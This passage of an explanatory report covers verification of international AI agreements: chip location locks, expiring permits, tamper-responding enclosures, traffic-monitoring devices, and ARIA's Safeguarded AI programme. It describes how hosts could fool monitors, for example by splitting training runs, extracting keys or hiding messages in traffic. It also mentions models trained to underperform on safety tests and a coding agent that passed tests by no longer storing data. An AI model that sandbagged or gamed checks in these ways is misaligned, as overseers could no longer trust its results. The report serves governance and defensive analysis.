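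Armed forces would resist revealing where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest putting military data centres inside shipping containers. Both states would inspect a container at a joint facility, and its owner would then move it to a secret location while sensors reported any tampering. Harack and colleagues describe this idea as highly speculative.

Finding a hidden system may not be enough either. A government that learns of one from a spy may keep quiet to protect the source, which prevents it from confronting the host state or convincing its allies.

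### How mature are the tools?

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even after that effort.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most of the methods ready for use help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. It also found that the methods treaties need most, including remote attestation strong enough for governance, are still in research and development.

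| Tool | What it would show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | A file has not changed | In everyday use |
| Proof checkers | A certificate is valid | In everyday use, but seldom against deliberate cheats |
| Inspections, seals and cameras | The declared equipment is in place and unaltered | Well established for nuclear arms, but not for AI data centres |
| Attestation and confidential computing | Which software a chip is running, without exposing its data | On sale, but not secure enough against a state that owns the chip |
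| Network monitoring | Which data went in and out | Research |
| Neutral data centre | The results of checks on secret files | Proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A claim about secret files is true | Works on small models, with higher costs for larger ones |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible with existing technology, but not in use for export controls |

The best-developed tools are for checking the certificate itself, and the weakest point is confirming that the certificate applies to a physical machine on the host's territory. Under a treaty that took effect now, states would have to rely on inspectors to confirm this, and accept more doubt than the proof alone would suggest.

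### What would the two states still argue about?

Once the inspecting state's checkers accept the certificate, the two governments no longer need to argue about whether the host's engineers reasoned correctly or honestly, or which tests they chose. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that this part of the process requires very little trust between the parties.

States could still disagree about the specification, such as whether a blackout risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is acceptable, or about the world model, such as how often transmission lines fail. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants better tools for auditing them.

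A dishonest government would focus there too, because it would be unlikely to get a false proof past several good checkers. A government that only wanted to delay its rival could keep questioning assumptions for years.

A proof about the declared system cannot show that this system is the one running the grid, or that the host has no other system elsewhere. The inspecting state would depend on hardware, inspectors and intelligence to check those things, as states did with missiles.

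## Which narrower guarantees could an agreement use first?

Some guarantees need neither a model of the outside world nor a definition of harm, because they concern only what a chip or data centre does. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that several of these, such as geofencing (confining a machine to a set area) and remote kill switches, may be feasible even if the most ambitious forms of guaranteed-safe AI are not. They could also help confirm what a machine on the host's territory is really running, which is the weakest step in certifying a rival's system.

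The most detailed plan for building them is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can report on it, encrypt it or block it.

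| Guarantee | Property to prove | What must also be true of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Location lock | The chip works only if it has recently answered a trusted landmark within a set time | Nobody can copy the chip's private key or bypass the lock |
| Time limit | The chip never performs more operations than its permits allow | Nobody can forge a permit or reset the counter |
| Tamper response | If a sensor reading leaves its normal range, the chip erases its keys within a set time | Every way into the enclosure disturbs a sensor, and erasure is faster than theft |
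| Data-centre rule | No job starts without authorisation, and no model exceeds an agreed total of computation | The rule covers every AI chip in the building, and no hidden connection avoids it |

Formal verification can readily handle the properties in the middle column, since they concern small programs and circuits, and nearly all the doubt is about the entries in the last column.

### Chips that work in only one place

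Tegmark and Omohundro suggest giving each chip a GPS receiver and a rule about where it may operate. But a host could broadcast fake GPS signals from a transmitter next to the chip. Timing the chip's replies to a trusted landmark, as in the export check described earlier, is harder to fool, because a host can delay a signal but cannot speed it up.

A host that extracted the chip's private key could still copy it to a cheap device near the landmark, and that device would collect approvals on behalf of the distant chip.

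The check is also imprecise. Every tenth of a millisecond the chip takes to respond adds 15 kilometres to its possible distance. TechSpot cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who expects the method to show which country a chip is in. That would help against smuggling, but it would not show whether the chip is in a declared data centre or a secret one nearby.

In late 2026, the nearest thing to a location lock was the Chip Security Act, a proposed American requirement to verify where exported chips are. It was under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that timed signals are only one of several methods the Act would accept. Another is periodic on-site audits, which an owner could prepare for if the dates were predictable.

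The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who has designed chips, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already has a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

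Tracking a chip's location does not stop the chip from working there. Reuters reported that Foster originally planned to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. But the draft bill described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* does not require kill switches, and it prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

### Permits that run out

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose "mortal" AI, meaning programs that verified hardware refuses to run after an expiry date. The hardware needs a clock that the host cannot slow down or reset. They also suggest giving a chip a steady supply of digital tokens that it uses up as it works, which can be done without a clock.

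Suppose each token permits N operations. The chip keeps a counter, A, of how many operations it may still perform. Let T be the number of tokens it has accepted and W the number of operations it has performed. The claim to prove is:

W + A = N × T

All three quantities start at zero, so the claim is initially true. Accepting a token raises T by 1 and A by N, which adds N to both sides. Performing an operation raises W by 1 and lowers A by 1, which changes neither side. The claim therefore stays true. The chip stops when A reaches zero, so A is never negative and W can never exceed N × T.

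As in attestation, a new random number in each request prevents the host from reusing a token. Whoever issues the tokens can then shut the chip down by withholding them.

Smaller permits limit how much training a government could do after breaking a treaty. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that stops working unless its owner installs an approved update every three months. If training a dangerous system takes three months, a government could install the update, break the treaty the next day and almost finish training before its chips stopped. With daily permits, it could complete only about a ninetieth of the work.

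But a rival that issues daily permits can also shut down a country's AI within a day, including systems that run hospitals or power grids. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to sign any change to the rules, and discuss a category of work that the hardware would always allow. They acknowledge that a global system for controlling computation could be abused. A major power seems unlikely to accept such permits before it has accepted simpler forms of monitoring.

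### Enclosures that erase their keys

Location locks and permits both fail if the host can open the chip and take its private key. A tamper-responding enclosure is supposed to detect the intrusion and erase the key first. Tegmark and Omohundro list sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields, among others. Petrie and colleagues add an option for the device to blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

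Engineers can prove that the circuit erases the key whenever a sensor reading leaves its normal range. Proving that every possible intrusion disturbs a sensor is much harder, because it requires a model of everything an attacker could physically do. Tegmark and Omohundro want such proofs but list them among their unsolved problems.

False alarms also matter at the scale of a treaty. If each enclosure gives one false alarm per century, 100,000 enclosures will give about 1,000 a year. Inspectors would have to investigate each one as a possible breach, and a few real breaches could go unnoticed among them. A saboteur could also set off alarms to disable a data centre. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

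Parts of this technology exist. The company TamperSec is developing tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice from jonathan h. Researchers have also filled computer cases with radio waves, which an intruding object would disturb. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might simulate the inside of the case and work out how to avoid detection.

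Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor by extending an open-source security chip such as OpenTitan. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes laboratory attacks on that chip with lasers and electromagnetic pulses, assuming a very capable attacker with physical access to it. This is the right kind of test for a treaty device, though a government could spend far more on an attack than a laboratory.

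No complete flexHEG exists yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests starting with a box around existing chips and estimates that building the same security into the chips might take three to five years. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to rely on locks, seals and cameras.

### Data centres that refuse unauthorised work

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a data centre where an AI system allocates computing time to customers. The specification requires the centre to obey legal limits on computation and keep out unauthorised programs. A verified gatekeeper would check that every job is authorised before it starts.

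Even this simple rule needs care. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10^26 operations. A host could divide a training run into ten jobs of 2 × 10^25 operations, each starting from the weights that the last one saved. Every job would comply, but the finished model would have used twice the limit. The rule therefore has to follow the model from job to job:

total for the new model = operations in this job + totals of all the models it started from

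Each saved model would carry its total, signed by the hardware, and the gatekeeper would reject any model without a signed total. Petrie and colleagues want such devices to combine their records and confirm that a model stayed below a limit without revealing the exact total. A host could still train a new model on text written by a more powerful model, because text carries no such record.

Cloud companies already refuse jobs from customers without valid credentials, but they can change the software that does this. A treaty needs a rule that binds the owner of the data centre. In 2026, the proposals closest to use would place monitoring devices on the cables to detect violations, not prevent them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that such devices work only if they intercept all or nearly all communication.

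### Instruments that both sides can trust

An agreement can also apply formal verification to the inspectors' own equipment. An inspecting state needs to know that a monitoring device at the host's site reports accurately, and the host needs to know that the device reveals nothing it shouldn't. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades.

New START allowed inspectors to bring simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the precautions. The inspecting side sent its equipment 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present. The host also stored the equipment between visits. Inspectors checked that the counter responded to a known radioactive source, but hardly tested its internal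 software for tampering.

Confirming that an object *is* a warhead takes a much more revealing measurement. Researchers therefore developed information barriers, which take the measurement but show the inspector only "pass" or "fail". Both sides then have to trust the barrier. That trust remains extremely difficult to establish, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, because a digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of parts too small for X-rays to show.

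Formal verification can help with the barrier's software, which has a short specification. The software must display "pass" if the measurement is within the agreed range and "fail" otherwise, and output nothing else. Displaying the correct result protects the inspector, and outputting nothing else protects the host, much as the proofs about seL4 cover both correctness and confidentiality. Vavrek and colleagues mention formal methods among the practices specialists recommend for such equipment.

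Even a verified barrier could leak secrets if inspectors were free to choose the range. Each answer could halve the possible values of a secret quantity, so 20 answers would narrow it down to about one part in a million. A proof checker that examines a host's secret AI system could leak information in the same way if inspectors could submit any specification they liked. The treaty therefore has to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them.

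A host could also tamper with the machine that runs the verified program. Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated this on a gamma-ray detector. Their attack duplicated 10% of the detected rays during inspection hours, so a host could remove 10% of the radioactive material from a warhead and still pass. The attack altered a software library while the detector was running, so checking a fingerprint of the main program would not have revealed it.

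Their countermeasure is to record how the instrument responds to a secret series of random settings, then repeat the series after the host has had access to the instrument. This detected both kinds of tampering they tried, but it is still a test and could miss tampering that has no effect under any of the chosen settings.

### Simple parts, or a device from each side

Kowitt and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden circuits by building an information barrier without digital chips. It has about 500 ordinary electrical components, each roughly centimetre-sized, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart.

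A generator sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within the agreed time windows and displays the count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal, which could contain secrets.

The count could still reveal something about the warhead's design, so the host puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Suppose 12% of the neutrons get through both the foil and the warhead. The foil might let through 30% and the warhead 40%, or the foil 60% and the warhead 20%, and the inspectors cannot tell which. But a second warhead of the same design behind the same foil will also give about 12%. Inspectors can therefore compare each warhead with a reference they know is genuine,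 such as one they picked from a randomly chosen deployed missile.

The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. But the researchers have not yet worked out how the two sides would approve the components, or how to check the neutron detector, its power supply and its cables.

AI inspectors cannot simplify their equipment this much, because a proof checker needs a computer and a data centre's cables carry millions of data packets a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* instead describes a design in which each side relies on its own processors and watches the other's. The monitoring device sends fingerprints of the traffic to the inspecting state through an optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the host a copy of the light, so the host can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving but cannot change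 them.

The host might also try to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Internet traffic contains some arbitrary numbers, such as connection identifiers, which could carry a hidden message. The device replaces them with random ones, but if one side chose the replacements, it could hide messages in those too. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot control the result.

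Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared in April 2026, but its designers estimated that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. That is a small enough project for governments to try before they agree on any treaty.

States would similarly need to trust a flexHEG's guarantee processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers reviewing an existing design, developing a new one jointly, and using redundant designs. For example, an AI chip might run a job only if one processor from each state approved it. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to authorise a forbidden job. But either state could halt the other's chips, and the host would have to make sure that neither processor leaked the host's secrets.

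### What the hardware cannot judge

If their physical assumptions hold, these devices can establish where and when a computation ran, how large it was and who authorised it, but not that the AI system is safe. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the guarantee processor cannot distinguish the two uses.

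Hardware could require developers to run a safety test during training, and could stop the training if the model failed. This would prove that the test took place and what the score was. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that making such tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer has trained the model to underperform.

A treaty could still use these devices to enforce limits that governments had chosen for other reasons, such as a cap on training computation or a list of buildings where a particular model may run. Governments would have to keep reviewing those limits, because if better training methods allowed someone to build a dangerous system with half the permitted computation, the devices would still correctly report that their owners were complying.

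## What happened when the British government funded the idea?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious, risky research. Its programme directors usually serve for three years and can drop projects that aren't working. Dalrymple, one of the first directors, suggested in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without being harmed by it. ARIA committed £59 million to testing this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began work in mid-2024.

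### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple published the first version of the programme's thesis, ARIA's term for a founding plan, in February 2024. He proposed building a gatekeeper that would check a proof about an AI system's behaviour before letting the system run something like a power grid. Frontier models would help people write the world model, search for the proofs and train a controller that was easy to verify.

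Dalrymple's thesis divided the work into three parts, each of which was supposed to answer a common objection:

| Part | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Software with which experts who are not mathematicians can write world models and specifications for their own field |
| Machine learning | An AI system that provably met such a specification would not be competitive | A controller, tested in simulation, with a proved limit on risk and better performance than uncertified ones |
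| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because ordinary AI would be available | An organisation that relies on one in its daily operations |

Candidates for the demonstration included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understood and could predict, and that were difficult mainly because they had so many parts. These were sensible problems to start with, but solving them would not have shown whether anyone could specify harm to a whole society.

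The demonstrations had a political purpose. Dalrymple thought that most people considered quantitative safety guarantees either impossible or too slow and unprofitable to bother with. He wanted to create a worldwide scientific consensus on four points:

- Developers can make progress while using frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
- Such systems could eventually defend humanity well enough against rogue AI.
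- Reaching that stage would take less than 15 years.
- Along the way, the guaranteed systems would yield more than 5% of the economic value that unrestricted AI could.

For example, if unrestricted AI could generate £1 trillion, the guaranteed systems would have to generate more than £50 billion. Dalrymple argued that if all four points were true, the major powers could reach a cooperative Nash equilibrium, in which no party would gain by breaking an agreement while the others kept it. His figures of 15 years and 5% came from a simplified model of the choices those powers face, so they are only a rough guide.

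He also planned joint workshops, research visits and arrangements to share information with other countries. He gave priority to countries whose citizens are exempt from the vetting that Britain requires of many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. These countries include the United States but not China, so the programme was better placed from the start to build agreement among Britain's allies than between rivals.

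### Cancelling the machine-learning work

ARIA had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. According to ARIA's funding page, up to five teams received money to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline.

Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model released in the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the skills the non-profit was supposed to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for them. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably select none of the teams, its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

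Dalrymple was right about proofs. Within a year, general models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written many millions of lines of proofs about widely used software.

But the £18 million was also meant to pay for other work, including methods for training controllers that perform well and are easy to verify. Those methods are still needed even if finding proofs becomes easy, because an unsafe or poorly structured controller may have no usable proof. The cancellation also removed the programme's most direct test of whether a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones. ARIA stopped this work because it expected the skills to come from elsewhere, so the decision is not evidence that certified controllers are uncompetitive.

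ARIA moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple expected AI companies to use the tools too, because the companies need difficult tasks to train their next models on. A proof checker is also much harder for a model in training to exploit than a set of tests.

### Why ARIA stopped counting on a gatekeeper for powerful AI

In early 2026, ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, but let the first-round projects finish. This time, the reason had more to do with how companies release AI than with mathematics.

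ARIA had hoped to show that customers could get what they needed from powerful AI through a gatekeeper, at far less risk than through a general chat service. This would have reduced the danger most if developers had offered their riskiest models only through gatekeepers, because people who can use a model directly can bypass the gatekeeper. ARIA explained the cancellation on its programme page, saying that AI had advanced faster than projected and that this had disproved an earlier hypothesis that companies might keep the riskiest dual-use AI (AI with both beneficial and harmful uses) from open release.

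That spring, after almost three years as director, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run Safeguarded AI since before its launch, succeeded him. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal result of fixed terms, and the change of director does not in itself suggest that anything had gone wrong.

Ammann published the second thesis in May 2026, judging that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents involving AI by making it much cheaper to build software and infrastructure with proofs of safety.

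This judgement deserves some weight because the people who made it had strong reasons to hope for the opposite. But it is a forecast, and Ammann cited no government that had considered gatekeepers and rejected them. It also concerns a very ambitious consensus to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Two states that wanted to certify the controller of a shared power grid would need to agree on far less.

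Timing was a problem even in the earlier version of the plan. In the timetable from the 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, leading AI companies would commit to the approach by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would start building the system by 2029. Around the end of 2024, one of the explanation's two authors reviewed the plan and strongly praised Dalrymple for building coalitions and raising money, but found international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected. The reviewer thought the plan would probably not be ready in time.

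Rapid progress in AI both helped and hurt Dalrymple's strategy. It made proofs easier to produce, which should shorten the 15 years he had allowed. But it also gave governments and companies more to gain from using unrestricted AI immediately, and less time to negotiate an alternative.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

The second thesis made cybersecurity the first area of application. Ammann explained why in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, published in SoTA Letters. AI models had begun to find security flaws that experts had missed for decades, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Attackers and defenders benefit about equally from this ability, but an attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a fix and install it on systems that may be old or impossible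 to switch off for long.

Each correction also removes only one flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. Ammann compared the necessary work to the effort before 2000, when programmers fixed a vast amount of software that could not handle the new date.

Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall as a first target. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send messages over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. A verified device at each end could protect such a connection while leaving the old equipment in place.

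ARIA split £22 million among eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under the call, teams work in eight-week cycles, and in each cycle an independent red team attacks what they have built. This should expose flaws that the proofs do not cover, such as a false assumption about the hardware. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led HACMS, the American programme that tested verified vehicles in a similar way.

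One target Ammann suggested, the proof checkers themselves, would be directly useful for a treaty. She argued that if AI systems are going to produce huge numbers of proofs, it matters even more that the checkers never accept a false one.

Cybersecurity is also easier to specify than most other areas. A proof that a firewall discards every malformed message needs a description of the messages and the device, but not a model of human behaviour. By starting there, ARIA moved closer to conventional formal verification and postponed the hardest part of guaranteed-safe AI, modelling the outside world. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She acknowledges that writing the right specification for a real system is still difficult, even in cybersecurity.

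### What the teams had produced by late 2026

The theory teams, mostly mathematicians and computer scientists at universities, had to design formal languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The languages must let engineers combine descriptions of very different things, such as a computer program, the flow of electricity and the chance of a storm. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. Several of the teams had finished their projects by late 2026, but in May of that year Ammann still described the definition as a goal of the programme.

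One result came in April 2026, when Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions. Engineers can use such a function to prove that a machine will settle at its target. If they can combine the functions for separate parts into one for the whole machine, they don't have to analyse every combination of the parts' states at once.

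Other teams are building the software platform, for which ARIA offered £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). Ammann wants the platform to work like a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. If a thousand AI agents were verifying different parts of a large program, each could use any result in the database without trusting the agent that supplied it, and adding a new result would not mean rechecking the old ones. In late 2026, ARIA was still building and testing these tools.

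Work on the physical applications has mostly been preparatory. ARIA supported nine teams in the first round, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It also identified promising uses for guaranteed-safe AI and is now working with companies to build and test them.

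The verification company Galois is developing a benchmark called Metron with ARIA's support. It will measure how well AI systems can reason formally about code, and where they fail. The eight cybersecurity projects began too recently to have produced many results.

ARIA has not announced a working gatekeeper for a real power grid, supply chain or clinical trial. Around the end of 2024, a reviewer of the plan had already complained that there were no prototypes at all, and called this the main obstacle to recommending such designs to policymakers. The reviewer suggested starting with an AI that plays a video game like *Super Mario* while reasoning over a set of possible world models. If this was easy, someone should have done it already, and if it was hard, people considering the plan needed to know.

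Another reviewer, sceptical of the whole approach, also thought Dalrymple should have started with small prototypes that tested his most doubtful assumptions, instead of paying for so much basic mathematics. This reviewer expected the prototypes to fail, and saw that as a reason to build them early.

The criticism still applies to the most distinctive parts of Dalrymple's design. Engineers wrote the microgrid controller's world model by hand, whereas a prototype of the full design would need a set of models drafted by AI and audited by people. Testing such a set in even a simple game would show whether it can be cautious and still leave the AI anything useful to do.

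The programme has not yet answered or confirmed any of the three objections that Dalrymple set out to address in 2024. ARIA cancelled the controller and the second round of physical applications before anyone could see whether they would work. Even so, the lack of a small demonstration after more than two years is mild evidence that the full design is harder to build than its supporters hoped.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann may invite another round of applications that year, depending on how quickly AI-assisted verification spreads from software to other kinds of engineering. She also lists as unresolved whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. This matters because the tools rely on AI systems that will do the work when asked, even though no one has to trust the AI that writes a proof.

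## Could certified systems keep pace with uncertified ones?

A treaty based on certificates would achieve little if companies and governments preferred uncertified AI. Their preference would depend largely on the safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with the safer design. ARIA cancelled the work that would have measured this tax most directly, so most of the evidence comes from verified software.

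### What the tax consists of

For the AI controller of a shared power grid, the tax has four parts:

| Part | What it involves | When the operator pays |
|---|---|---|
| World model and specification | Engineers describe the lines, generators and weather, and the two states agree on what counts as a blackout | Once per grid, plus corrections as the grid changes |
| Proof | Computers search for a certificate | Whenever the gatekeeper or the world model changes |
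| Slower operation | The gatekeeper checks each command before it takes effect | Every time the system acts |
| Refused tasks | The gatekeeper blocks a cheaper plan because the verifier cannot prove it safe | Every time a useful action lacks a proof |

An operator can often reduce refusals by running the system more slowly. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA describes a design in which a backup controller takes over if the verifier runs out of time. Suppose the verifier can prove 90% of useful actions safe within a second and 99% within a minute. A system that plans tomorrow's electricity supply can wait the minute and lose 1% of useful actions, while one that has to respond to a fault within a second loses 10%.

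In the microgrid described earlier, both costs were close to zero. Most uses of frontier AI have no such simple limits to check.

### Spreading the cost over many systems

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the extra cost of certification can fall over time. A developer that relies on thorough testing has to pay for it again with each new AI system, and is tempted each time to cut corners. Developers can reuse a good specification and verification method for many systems, so each new one should cost much less to certify.

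Suppose testing costs £6 million per system, while certification costs £100 million to set up and then £1 million per system. After 20 systems, both approaches have cost £120 million. Every later system is £5 million cheaper to certify than to test.

The argument works if the 20 systems can share a world model. A model of a power grid can be reused for every later controller for that grid, but little of it will help to certify a system for a hospital. People use a frontier system for thousands of things, so its developer might have to repeat the setup work many times.

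Proofs also have to fit together, and at present they often don't. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* complains of dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the programming language C. If one team proves an operating system correct under one description and another team proves an application correct under a different one, nobody can simply join the two proofs. Galois calls verified systems rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. (It sells verification services, but this is a complaint about its own field.)

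Somebody also has to pay the first £100 million. A single company may not want to if its competitors will benefit too, but governments could pay instead. Dalrymple's thesis made ARIA's basic tools open-source by default, partly so that they could one day support a global system in which rivals check each other's certificates. Developers would then pay only to certify each new system.

### The falling price of a proof

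For most software, proofs used to cost more than they were worth. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that the seL4 proof took about half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, a proof for a 100,000-line program would take more than 200 person-years. The bugs in most programs cost less than that much labor, and users bear much of that cost instead of the company that could have prevented the bugs. Even the makers of medical devices and aircraft seldom used formal methods.

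AI has made computer-checkable proofs faster and less expensive to write, though the savings in time may be much larger than the savings in money. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with a computer-checkable version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that experts working at the traditional pace would have needed 132,800 hours to write the checkable version. OpenAI needed 17 hours. A commenter estimated that the computing cost one or two million dollars, about as much as roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If these rough figures are right, AI cut the time by a factor of nearly 8,000 but the cost by a factor of only about 13.

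When AI writes the program as well, a proof can save work. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, a case study by Hickey (2026), supports this. In five weeks, Hickey directed a small group of AI agents, running on ordinary consumer subscriptions, to produce a verified compiler, a simple operating program and a processor design that was sent for manufacture. No person reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey argues that the proof checker made this speed possible because it let one person leave the agents to work without trusting them.

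Hickey acknowledges that the result has limits. In the first version of the chip submitted for manufacture, only 32% of the one-bit memory cells came from designs that the proof checker had checked. AI agents wrote the designs for the rest in a conventional hardware language. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others could do the same.

Proofs may lead to faster programs. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The changed database passed every test. If the agent had been required to prove that users could always retrieve what they had stored, the proof checker would have rejected this change, but the agent could still have tried other drastic ones. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying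 critical parts of a blockchain often made the software simpler and sometimes more efficient.

### Who is using verified code?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that AI has made formal verification mainstream, citing a surge of start-ups and interest from the leaders of the main AI coding tools. But hearing that a system has been "formally verified" does not make Keles much more confident in it, because people use the phrase for very different things.

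Much important software still has no proof. Raft is a widely used method for keeping copies of a database consistent when some computers fail. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) lists eight products that use Raft or something similar and reports finding no published machine-checked proof for any of them, although tests had exposed failures in such software. Teams often give up on verification when it would take longer than their project allows. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers programs under 200,000 lines the safer targets for verification, but says even these take substantial resources.

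Developers can also get much of the benefit without finishing a proof. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool. With a couple of short prompts, he had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of the company's code into formal languages, which led to 16 proposed corrections. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it does not show the code is correct. A company that stopped there would have better software but no certificate. Commercial demand may therefore fund the tools that a treaty needs without producing the certificates.

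### Could developers move a network's knowledge into verified code?

Certified systems could nearly keep pace with uncertified ones if most of what a frontier system can do could be rewritten as verified software. Similarly, a scientist who discovers a better way to fly a rocket writes the method down as a program for other people to verify, instead of flying the rocket. Cats cannot write programs, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. Tegmark conjectures that this fraction will keep rising as neural networks become more intelligent.

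Even if the conjecture is true, verified software could fall further behind. Suppose a network's abilities are worth 100 units and developers can extract 20% of them into verified software. A later network's abilities are worth 1,000 units, and developers can extract 60%. The verified software has improved from 20 units to 600, but the lead held by anyone who runs the network directly has grown from 80 units to 400.

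Tegmark has not measured what fraction of a network's skills can be written down explicitly. People recognise faces and judge whether a joke will offend without being able to write down how they do it, and a network's most valuable skills may be similar.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that building verified software instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive, because explicit programs will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is glad to use verified software where it performs better, but he expects the remaining tasks to go to neural networks, and somebody will have to deal with the risks.

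He also thinks that a world of verified tools would be unstable, because a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and sending the answer to a robot. The tool's certificate would not cover what the agent does.

His criticism is convincing against Tegmark's proposal to stop deploying powerful networks, but less so against a gatekeeper, which leaves the network in use. With a gatekeeper, the performance lost depends on how many of the network's useful actions a verifier can approve.

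### A year's halt and a robot factory

Kolly and Segerie worried about delay, judging that Dalrymple's original plan would require the leading AI companies to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, or longer if simulating the world needed a lot of computing power. Because the plan also depends on help from AI that is already close to human-level general intelligence, the companies would have to stop when each thought it was about to win, and one refusal could ruin the plan.

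This estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, and it concerns the most ambitious version of guaranteed-safe AI. A gatekeeper for a power grid, for example, would not require anyone to stop training models. But the estimate shows why delay may be the hardest part of the tax to accept, since a company can raise money to cover higher costs but cannot recover a lost year.

A later reviewer of the plan doubted that it would leave AI enough to do. The reviewer thought a robot factory designed by a superhuman AI was close to the minimum that AI must provide to be useful, but found it quite implausible that anyone could prove such a factory safe. The reviewer raised similar questions about household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and objects that an AI designs.

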